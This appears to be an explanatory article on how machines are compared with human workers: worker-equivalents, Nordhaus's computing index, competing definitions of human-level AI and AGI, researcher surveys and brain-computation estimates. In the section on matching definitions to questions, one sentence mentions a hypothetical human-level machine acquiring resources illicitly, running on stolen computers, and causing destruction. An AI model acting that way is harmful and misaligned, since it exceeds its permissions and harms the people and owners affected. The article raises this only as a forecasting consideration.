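# Comparing machines with people by price and speed: how "as smart as a human" claims are made and tested

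## What it means to say a machine equals so many people

For well over a century, people have rated calculating machines, and later computers, by how many human workers or minds they match. These comparisons appear in advertising, economic history and forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI). In an early example, an 1894 article reported that an adding machine then new in the banks of Providence never made a mistake and did the work of "two or three active clerks". The Early Office Museum, a website on the history of office equipment, identifies the machine as the Burroughs Registering Accountant, which had gone on sale two years earlier for $475.

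A complete claim of this kind has the form "a machine that costs P does task T at quality Q in time S, and so equals N people." N is a worker-equivalent, the machine's output expressed as the number of people who would produce it, and it depends on the other four values. If one result in ten is wrong, someone has to find and redo the bad ones, and that labour should be counted as part of the machine's cost. If the machine needs a week for what a person finishes in an hour, it may be too slow for work with a deadline, even if it is cheap.

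Most published claims omit at least two of the parts. The 1894 sentence gives a task (adding) and a quality (no errors), but no price or time. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of when $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain give a price but no task, quality or time.

N is also ambiguous, even when a claim states all its other parts. Suppose a machine does in one hour what a person does in ten, and each hour of running it costs twice the person's hourly wage. Matching its speed would take ten people, but a dollar spent on the machine buys only five times as much work as a dollar spent on wages, so N could be ten or five. Both are reasonable readings of "equals N people", so a claim is hard to check unless it says which one it uses.

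### Capacity and finished work

Analysts calculate N, the number of people a machine equals, in one of two ways. The capacity method divides the machine's measured computing power by an estimate of the human brain's. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998). He compared the way the human retina detects edges and motion with computer programs that do a similar job, and estimated the retina's computing power at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Because the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, he estimated the whole brain's at 100 million MIPS. On that estimate, a computer rated at one million MIPS equals a hundredth of a person.

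In the task route, an evaluator gives a person and a machine the same job, checks that both results are good enough, and compares how long each took or how much each cost.

The capacity route gives a number for any machine of known speed, including machines that nobody has built yet. Its weakness is that a computer with the computing capacity of a brain but no suitable program does nothing an employer would pay for. The task route needs no theory of the brain, but its result holds only for the task tested, and applying it to a whole job takes further argument.

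The two routes can give very different answers, and Nordhaus (2002), *The Progress of Computing*, contains both. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, found that a personal computer of 2002 had 75 billion times the computing power of a person doing sums by hand. Towards the end of the paper, drawing on Moravec and Kurzweil, he put the brain at 10^15 operations per second, which made the best personal computers of the day about a millionth of a person. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 10^17. Both calculations could be correct, because a person doing sums by hand turns almost none of the brain's estimated capacity into arithmetic.

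### Units, and how to get both sides into the same one

The capacity route now usually measures computers in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), the number of additions, multiplications and similar operations a computer performs each second. An older measure, MIPS (millions of instructions per second), counts instructions of any kind. The choice between them matters because their price trends differ. In Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's price data, which appear in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years. Over sixty years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 800.

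Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, add another unit, the token. A token is the piece of text a model handles at one step, roughly three quarters of an English word, and developers commonly charge by the million tokens. Tokens are closer to output than FLOP/s are, but they still don't measure work, because a model can write ten thousand tokens and get the answer wrong.

The price of those tokens is an inference cost, the cost of running a trained model on a task. Training, the computation that produces the model, is a separate expense that the developer pays up front. How much it adds to the cost of each task depends on how many tasks the model performs. If training cost $100 million, it would add ten cents per task over a billion tasks, or $100,000 per task over a thousand. An analyst who counts only inference treats training much as an employer treats a clerk's schooling,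 as something already paid for. That seems fair when a customer is deciding what to buy, but less fair when the question is the total cost of producing the machine's work.

A wage is paid by the hour, but a computer's price is a lump sum, so the price must be converted to an hourly charge before one can be divided by the other. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, uses a standard method. It charges each machine 10 percent of its price a year for interest on the money tied up in it and another 10 percent for depreciation, spreads the total over 2,000 hours of use a year, and adds operating costs. The hourly capital charge is therefore the purchase price divided by 10,000. For a Dell desktop that sold for $809 in late 2005, this comes to about eight cents, excluding electricity and the operator's wage. The 2002 working paper version assumed 20 percent depreciation,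 which would raise the charge to about twelve cents.

Dollars per hour works for comparing a machine with a person when both work at the same pace. They seldom do, so dollars per result is usually the safer unit. It is the hourly cost multiplied by the hours each result takes.

In a 1909 sales demonstration, the Burroughs Adding Machine Company claimed that a clerk paid eight dollars a week would take nine minutes to list and add a long column of ledger figures by hand. The same clerk would take a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. Nordhaus cites this factor of six as one of the few early comparisons of a machine with a person.

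That test compares six clerks with one clerk using a machine, so the cost of the clerk must be added to the cost of the machine. If each works 2,000 hours a year and the machine is bought at its 1892 price of $475, the clerk costs 20 cents an hour and the machine a little under five. The column then costs 3 cents by hand and about 0.6 cents with the machine, a saving closer to fivefold than sixfold. The difference is small because the machine was cheap compared with the clerk. An expensive machine could cancel the saving entirely.

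### Nordhaus's index of computing

Nordhaus wanted a single series running from pencil and paper to the modern personal computer, so the unit had to be something a clerk could do. Manual calculation is set at 1, and as a rough guide that means a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80. To place early machines on the same scale Nordhaus used a formula of Moravec's:

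power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The lower half is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the clerk it is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds. The upper half represents the information each operation delivers, and it rises with the length of the numbers and the size of the memory. A five-digit number is about 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus allows the clerk 3.3 bits of memory, enough for one decimal digit. The upper half is therefore also about 16, so the clerk scores 1.

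Addition speed is a poor guide to what later computers do, so Nordhaus linked other measures to it as the machines changed. For the decades after the Second World War, these include a broader formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. For recent machines, they are benchmark suites, standard sets of programs that include playing chess, compiling code and simulating fluids. The series covers 253 devices. The best devices before the war ran at between ten and 100 times manual speed. The trend breaks at about 1944, after which growth is very fast. The VAX 11-780, a standard reference machine for later benchmarks, ran at about 150 million times manual speed.

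By 2006, the last year of the data, the improvement since manual calculation was a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, "depending upon the standard used". The detailed results give slightly different endpoints and show where the spread comes from.

| What Nordhaus compared | Improvement, 1850 to 2006 | What the ratio means |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.05 trillion | Units of manual calculation needed to keep pace with one machine |
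| Cost in constant dollars | 7.1 trillion | Calculation per dollar in 2006 against calculation per dollar by hand in 1850 |
| Cost in hours of wages | 73 trillion | Calculation that an hour's pay buys from a machine against what an hour of manual work yields |

The two cost figures differ because wages rose. A million units of calculation take a clerk a million seconds, or 278 hours. Nordhaus prices that at $458 in 2006 money, which implies a wage of about $1.65 an hour. A clerk in 2006 would have wanted roughly ten times as much. The ratio of 73 trillion therefore applies to someone choosing in 2006 between a clerk with a pencil and a personal computer, while a historian tracking the price of calculation over time would use 7.1 trillion.

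The ratios have kept growing. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the series to 2022 using processor benchmarks and found that performance had risen about a hundredfold since 2000, with a slowdown from around 2015.

### Why this does not make a computer trillions of clerks

The index is sound as a comparison of arithmetic, because a clerk and a computer do the same sums, anyone can check the answers, and both can be timed. Nordhaus also tested whether linking so many different measures had distorted the index. A 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions of five-digit numbers and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. Nordhaus reports that, under Moravec's formula, those times made the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion in the index.

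The figures agree a little less closely than they seem to. The formula as printed, with 32-bit words and a few billion bits of memory, gives something nearer 150 billion. By time alone, the Dell added 22 billion times as fast as the clerk, taking about a third of a billionth of a second against the clerk's seven seconds. The 22 billion figure is the better estimate of how many clerks it would take to match the Dell at addition, because the index also rises with memory and longer numbers.

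The ratio also depends on which person the machine is compared with. In the 2002 paper, the reference clerk took ten seconds to add and two minutes to multiply, with 99 percent accuracy. The 2007 clerk is about 50 percent faster and has no accuracy requirement. Differences in skill can be larger. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan needed 120. Nordhaus estimates that a champion with an abacus is about four and a half times as fast as a person calculating by hand, while someone with the lowest Japanese abacus licence is only about 10 percent faster. These differences matter little for a ratio in the trillions, but they could overturn a claim that a machine equals two or three people.

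A larger problem is that arithmetic was only part of a clerk's job. Clerks also had to read handwriting, notice missing invoices and answer customers who disputed their bills. Suppose adding took up half of the week. A machine that adds six times as fast would then let one clerk do the work of 1.7. Even a machine that adds a trillion times as fast would let one clerk do the work of at most two, because the other half of the week's work takes as long as before. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, if adding is a share *a* of the job and the machine speeds it up *k* times, one clerk with the machine equals 1 ÷ (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*) clerks without it.

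The same formula may explain how a machine that added six times as fast came to do the work of "two or three active clerks". With *k* at six, the machine equals two clerks if adding took 60 percent of the day and three if it took 80 percent. Those shares seem believable for a bank in the 1890s, though this is only a guess.

Nordhaus's figures count against equating computers with trillions of clerks, a conclusion he did not draw. Computing power per hour worked in the United States, measured in units of manual calculation, was about 0.001 in 1900, about one by the middle of the century and about 10^12 by 2005. If each unit were a clerk, every American at work in 2005 would have had a trillion assistants, but the economy did not grow as though they had. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 2.3 percent of the capital stock in 2000. Nordhaus also thought that the value of an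 extra calculation had probably fallen about as fast as its cost. When arithmetic is almost free, people use it for things they would never have hired a clerk to do, such as redrawing a screen many times a second.

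## Choosing a definition of human-level

Whether a machine counts as human-level depends on how much of a person's work it must match, and people who claim that a machine is human-level often don't specify this. The Dell desktop that added 22 billion times as fast as a clerk could not answer a customer who disputed a bill. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks, had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither of them named a definition or a test. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack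 essential faculties.

The definition of human-level AI can affect contracts. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, an event that affects Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how the panel would decide.

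Anyone defining "human-level" has to decide how much the machine may cost to run, which people it must match, in which abilities and on how many tasks, and whether it must be commercially available.

### At any cost or at human cost

AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies forecasts of AI, distinguishes two common meanings of "human-level". A machine is human-level at any cost if it can do what a person can do, regardless of how much it costs to run or how slowly it works. It is human-level at human cost if it can do the same for no more than the person would be paid.

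The time between a machine first matching human work at any cost and matching it at human cost could be long or short. Suppose a machine does everything a worker on $100,000 a year does, but costs $10 billion a year to run. To match the worker's cost, its running cost must fall tenfold five times. If only hardware improved, with FLOP/s per dollar rising tenfold every 7.7 years, that would take about 38 years. If better software also helped and the running cost fell tenfold every year, it would take five years.

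AI Impacts thought that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short gap between human-level AI at any cost and human-level AI at human cost. But some applications do cost more, and an early machine might also be much slower than a person, so the group drew no firm conclusion about the gap's length. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), Katja Grace complained that people imagine the two arriving together, apparently because they have no separate words for them. Grace thought the any-cost machine could come years earlier and should arguably cause much less economic excitement.

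### Which people and which abilities

How hard it is to reach human level can depend heavily on which people the machine is compared with. The median adult can't translate a Polish contract into English, so a machine that garbles every second sentence still does better. Matching the median professional translator is much harder, and matching the best translator in the world is harder still. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers that used the median person paid to do each task as the standard. Once the group is chosen, the comparison also needs a human baseline, which is a measurement of how well that group does the task.

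OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. Their own definition leaves out physical work, which suits a study of minds, but a machine could meet it without being able to replace a plumber. AI Impacts sometimes uses a deliberately narrower definition, in which "human-level" means only that a machine is as good as a person at AI research.

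A definition of human-level also needs to specify how closely the machine's work must resemble a person's, because a machine may take a person's job without matching their work. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser while giving haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects, but very cheap. If that machine isn't human-level, then machines could replace everyone without any of them being human-level. If it is, the definition needs some limit on how much worse the haircut may be. It isn't enough to require that buyers prefer the machine's product to a person's, because many ordinary machines already meet that standard.

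### Every task or most, possible or on sale

If human-level meant competing with people at every task, a machine would fail if a few diners insisted on human waiters. AI Impacts thinks this bar is too high, since those diners' preferences would make little difference. The 2019 survey set the bar at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, drawn from a US government database of occupations.

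The missing tenth can matter a great deal, though. If it also takes up a tenth of the working week, Amdahl's law limits one worker with the machine to the output of ten workers without it. That would be a huge change, but the employer would still need the worker.

Definitions also differ on whether the machine must exist and whether it must be for sale. Morris and colleagues count what a system could do in principle, because laws and customs may keep a capable system out of use. A buyer comparing prices can count only what the systems on sale can do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and Astra then converted it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society therefore warned against crediting Astra with abilities that OpenAI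 had shown only in another system.

### Why the first human-level machine would not look human-level

If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, a machine qualifies only when its weakest skill reaches human level. Machine skills improve at different rates, so by then most of the others will have passed that level, some of them long before. Grace's example was that a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been far better than any person at arithmetic.

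IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. If the last skill needed for human-level AI arrived in 2030, a machine that could call on chess programs would have passed human level at chess 33 years earlier. Grace concluded that "human-level" is a misleading name, because people picture a machine competing with them on even terms, while the definition describes one they would call extremely superhuman.

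Effects people expect from human-level AI may come before any machine meets the definition. A job that needs only seven of ten skills is exposed to automation once machines have those seven, even if the other three are decades away.

Requiring only that a machine be competitive with a person overall, with superhuman talents making up for missing skills, would be less strict than requiring a perfect copy of the hairdresser's work. AI Impacts rejects this test as too weak because some microscopes would pass it. Companies will pay more for them than for an employee, which makes them superhuman by market value, but they have no agency or general intelligence and don't tend to put people out of work.

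Researchers now call AI systems' abilities "jagged" because they are uneven across tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that match or exceed experts on many benchmarks but still fail at other tasks, which makes it hard to rate them with a single number. Some critics would stop using humans as the standard altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human ability is itself a collection of specialised skills, and that researchers should measure how quickly and efficiently a system learns new ones. That may be a better guide to progress in AI, but it doesn't help someone compare the cost of a machine with a worker's wage.

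### How wording moved the forecasts

The best evidence that these choices matter comes from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Some estimated when the world would have "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were asked to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Under this definition, machines must beat human workers on both quality and cost at every task, but different machines can do different tasks.

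Other respondents estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their estimates were decades later than the estimates for machines doing every task. They should have been no later, because an occupation seems to be made of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The same gap appeared in the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and in the 2022 survey.

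| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | about 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. People answering about occupations may have had physical work in mind, or thought about adoption despite the instructions. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those answering about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. This could well account for much of the gap, since it makes people think about the hardest case, but we can't separate its effect from the other explanations using the survey.

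A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by certain years, and their answers implied an even chance within 34 years. Others were given probabilities and named the year by which HLMI would be that likely, and their answers implied an even chance within 17 years.

None of these dates should be used as a current forecast. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof about three years later. The respondents most often named occupations in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated.

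Later surveys changed the event being forecast, so they can't show whether the gap persists. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, with no condition on cost. Its median forecast was 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead covers a scenario of "rapid AI progress". A chart that showed the 2030 and 2047 dates together under the label "HLMI" would compare two definitions, as well as two groups of people answering at different times.

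### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues proposed a scale with two dimensions, performance and generality, rather than a single threshold. Performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a system that reaches it on a narrow task |
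|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early program that moved simulated blocks on command |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

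To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Levels of AGI" rated the best language models of September 2023 as Emerging AGI, judging them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks.

Some disagreements about whether AGI is here arise because people use the term for different levels of the scale. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to an essay claiming that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, and level 4 to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

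The scale is unfinished as a measuring instrument. The paper that proposes it doesn't choose the tasks and leaves the pass mark open, suggesting only that it would be a very high percentage, probably not 100. Until someone supplies both, a general rating is an informed opinion. Percentiles also don't convert into numbers of workers. A typist at the 99th percentile might be twice as fast as the median typist, while a mathematician at the 99th percentile might prove theorems that the median mathematician never would.

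### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and specifies the tasks used to test for it. The paper takes its ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built over decades by finding which test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points, divided among smaller abilities. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. A grader tests a model on the tasks by hand and adds up the points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

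| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The usual objection is to combining scores for different abilities into one total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a simple average treats abilities as interchangeable, so excellence in one can hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on storing memories. The system still earns nine points towards general intelligence, even though it can't retain anything from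 one session to the next.

The weights do not come from the psychology either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which predates the argument about AI, from the weights, which the people who adapted it chose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the marks to sensory and motor ability, so a machine with full marks for thought and none for sensing or movement would score 50 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills out entirely.

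Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They write that a total requires weights, that theirs are one possible set among many, and that they chose equal weights to reward breadth. They also warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

GPT-5's total depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. If each ability could count for anything between 5 and 15 percent, the total could be anywhere from 43.5 to 70.5. If the scores were multiplied together instead of added, it would be zero. But GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so its total would be at least as high under any weights, and a system with full marks on every ability would always score 100. The objection therefore mainly weakens statements like "57 percent of the way to AGI", and has little effect on the ranking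 of these two models or on the score that counts as AGI.

A model that lacks an ability may still do the job, but at a higher running cost. For example, developers make up for poor long-term memory by having the model reread large amounts of text each time, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as inefficient and computationally expensive.

### Profiles without a total

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, some of whom had co-written Levels of AGI, published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which proposes a method without a total score. The paper lists ten faculties, including attention, learning, planning and self-control, and social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people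 the system outperforms.

Because the paper gives no total score, nobody has to decide how heavily to weight memory against reasoning. Someone still has to combine several memory tasks into one memory score, but that is a smaller problem. The sample sets an easier standard than the skilled adults in Levels of AGI, at least for specialised work, because a system could write better code than most adults and still be a poor programmer. The paper contains only hypothetical profiles and reports that good tests are scarce for attention, learning and social cognition.

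They would also test the whole system, including its harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The choice of harness can decide the result. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society. "Human-level" therefore has to describe a model together with its harness, and a buyer should price the same combination.

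### Matching the definition to the question

For questions about jobs and wages, the definition should require the machine to do the work at human cost. An employer has no reason to replace a $100,000 worker with a machine that costs $10 billion a year, however capable it is. AI Impacts applies the same test to very fast economic growth and to the possibility that AI companies will use AI to speed up their own research, with each advance speeding up the next, because both depend on machine labour being cheap enough to use in bulk. For these purposes, the machine must also be available and have all the abilities the work requires, including physical ones.

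Levels of AGI and the ten-ability score can't be used to answer such questions because neither includes price. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people.

"Human-level at any cost" is the right definition for questions about what a system could do at all. AI Impacts gives two examples: how people will react to human-level AI, and whether such a machine might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. A machine running on stolen computers doesn't have to be cheaper than an employee. The definition also suits work that nobody has managed to do, such as solving an open problem in mathematics, because there is no human price to compare.

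## Estimating how much computing a brain does

The capacity method requires a figure for the speed of one human brain, which nobody can measure directly. An engineer can work out a chip's speed from its design, but there is no published design for the brain, and neuroscientists don't know which of its many electrical and chemical processes matter to thinking. Estimates of its computing power therefore range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, depending mainly on how much of the brain's biology the estimator thinks a computer would have to copy.

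### From the retina to the whole brain

*Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). The estimate starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it better than most of the brain. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals whether there is an edge or some movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Multiplying by 100,000 for the brain's larger size gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

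The last step is the shakiest, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec counts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, so scaling by neurons would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and put the brain at one million MIPS. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several ways of scaling up, including by mass, energy use and the number of synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another), with factors ranging from 1,000 to one million. Moravec defended scaling by size, arguing that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, while Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons.

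Moravec also checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special-purpose chips did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of the figure for a brain, and matched Garry Kasparov. This is consistent with the estimate if Kasparov could use about a thirtieth of his brainpower effectively at chess. Moravec found that plausible for Kasparov, though for hardly anyone else, and took it as support for the estimate.

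This is a weak check, because nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. If the brain had a capacity of only one million MIPS, Deep Blue would have had three times as much. That would also be easy to explain, since the machine used most of its computing on lines of play that a grandmaster would never consider.

The estimate also depends on very efficient software. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His figure is meant for programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. An estimate that assumes a computer must copy each neuron would be higher.

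### How the figure grows with detail

In a 2008 study of brain emulation, which means running a copy of a brain on a computer, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports these figures from it:

| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their electrical pulses | 10^18 |
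| The cell's chemistry (its "metabolome") | 10^25 |
| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most respondents thought the level of detail needed lay between individual neurons and the cell's chemistry. The computing power required differs by a factor of ten million across that range. Carlsmith cautions that the attendees are not a typical group of experts. The figures are also rough, and the one for individual neurons seems to be about ten times lower than the study's own method would give.

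However, an employer doesn't need an emulation. Copying a particular brain may require detail that doesn't affect how well it does a job, so the same work could take far less computing power.

### Counting signals between neurons

In a report for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

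The method that gets the most weight, the "mechanistic method", adds up the computation needed to model the signals between the brain's cells. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neuron on the other side, which makes that neuron more or less likely to fire. Processes inside a cell can affect the brain's work only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out much of the cell's chemistry.

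The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that each receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. Many earlier estimates used much higher rates, often around 100 per second, but the brain's energy supply seems to rule those out. By one calculation from 2003, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

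In the simplest model, a spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. A model that follows the response over time might need 40 FLOPs. Carlsmith allows up to 100 to leave room for other complications, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. For 10^11 neurons, Carlsmith allows between 100 and one million FLOP/s each, which again totals 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of the per-neuron range is roughly enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith allows a similar amount for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. He thinks other kinds of signalling, such as those involving non-neuronal cells called glia, add little because they are mostly slower, less precise or less common.

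Carlsmith started from one FLOP per spike at each synapse, then asked whether 10 or 100 times as much would cover the complications, so these matching ranges are not independent confirmation.

Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* records a similar view from a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind. Marblestone's best guess was 10 to 100 FLOPs per spike at each synapse, which would put the brain between 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Marblestone thought thousands of FLOPs would be very strange, because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms, each somewhat random. Marblestone advised Open Philanthropy and read a draft of the report, so this isn't a fully independent opinion either.

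The range could be too low because it includes no computation for a synapse when no spike is arriving. Some simulations update every synapse a thousand times a second. Even at one FLOP per update, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

Neurons may also do more computing than simple models allow. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed a network with seven layers, which Carlsmith estimates would use about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a brain with 10^11 neurons would need about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network was enough. Carlsmith doesn't give the result much weight on its own, partly because a smaller network might eventually prove sufficient and partly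 because matching what the brain does may not require predicting every spike so precisely.

The range could also be too high, because counting parts can overstate how much computing they do. For example, the V100, a graphics processor used for AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 it actually performs. Counting synapses could lead to the same kind of error, and there is some evidence that it does, because the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons can often be summed up in about ten variables.

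In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary, Carlsmith (2020) finds the arguments for lower computing estimates more compelling than those for higher ones, partly because it is easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that it is necessary.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

Moravec's calculation is an example of what Carlsmith calls the "functional method". This method involves choosing a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measuring the computing power the computer uses, and scaling that figure up to the whole brain.

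Newer models of the retina give much higher figures than Moravec's. Researchers have trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that retinal cells send down the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Multiplying by the same factors of 1,000 to one million puts the brain between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. But predicting each cell's spikes is a different task from finding edges and movement, and the networks may be larger than necessary, because nobody had yet worked out how small they could be made.

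Carlsmith also tried image recognition. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as a person, uses 10^9 FLOPs per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the program needs 10^10 FLOP/s. The middle version of the estimate then goes as follows:

1. Multiply by 100, because people recognise many more kinds of object and cope better with unfamiliar pictures. This gives 10^12 FLOP/s.
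2. Assume that the task takes up 1 percent of the capacity of the visual cortex, which has perhaps 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. The task then uses between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain.
3. Divide the first result by the second, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

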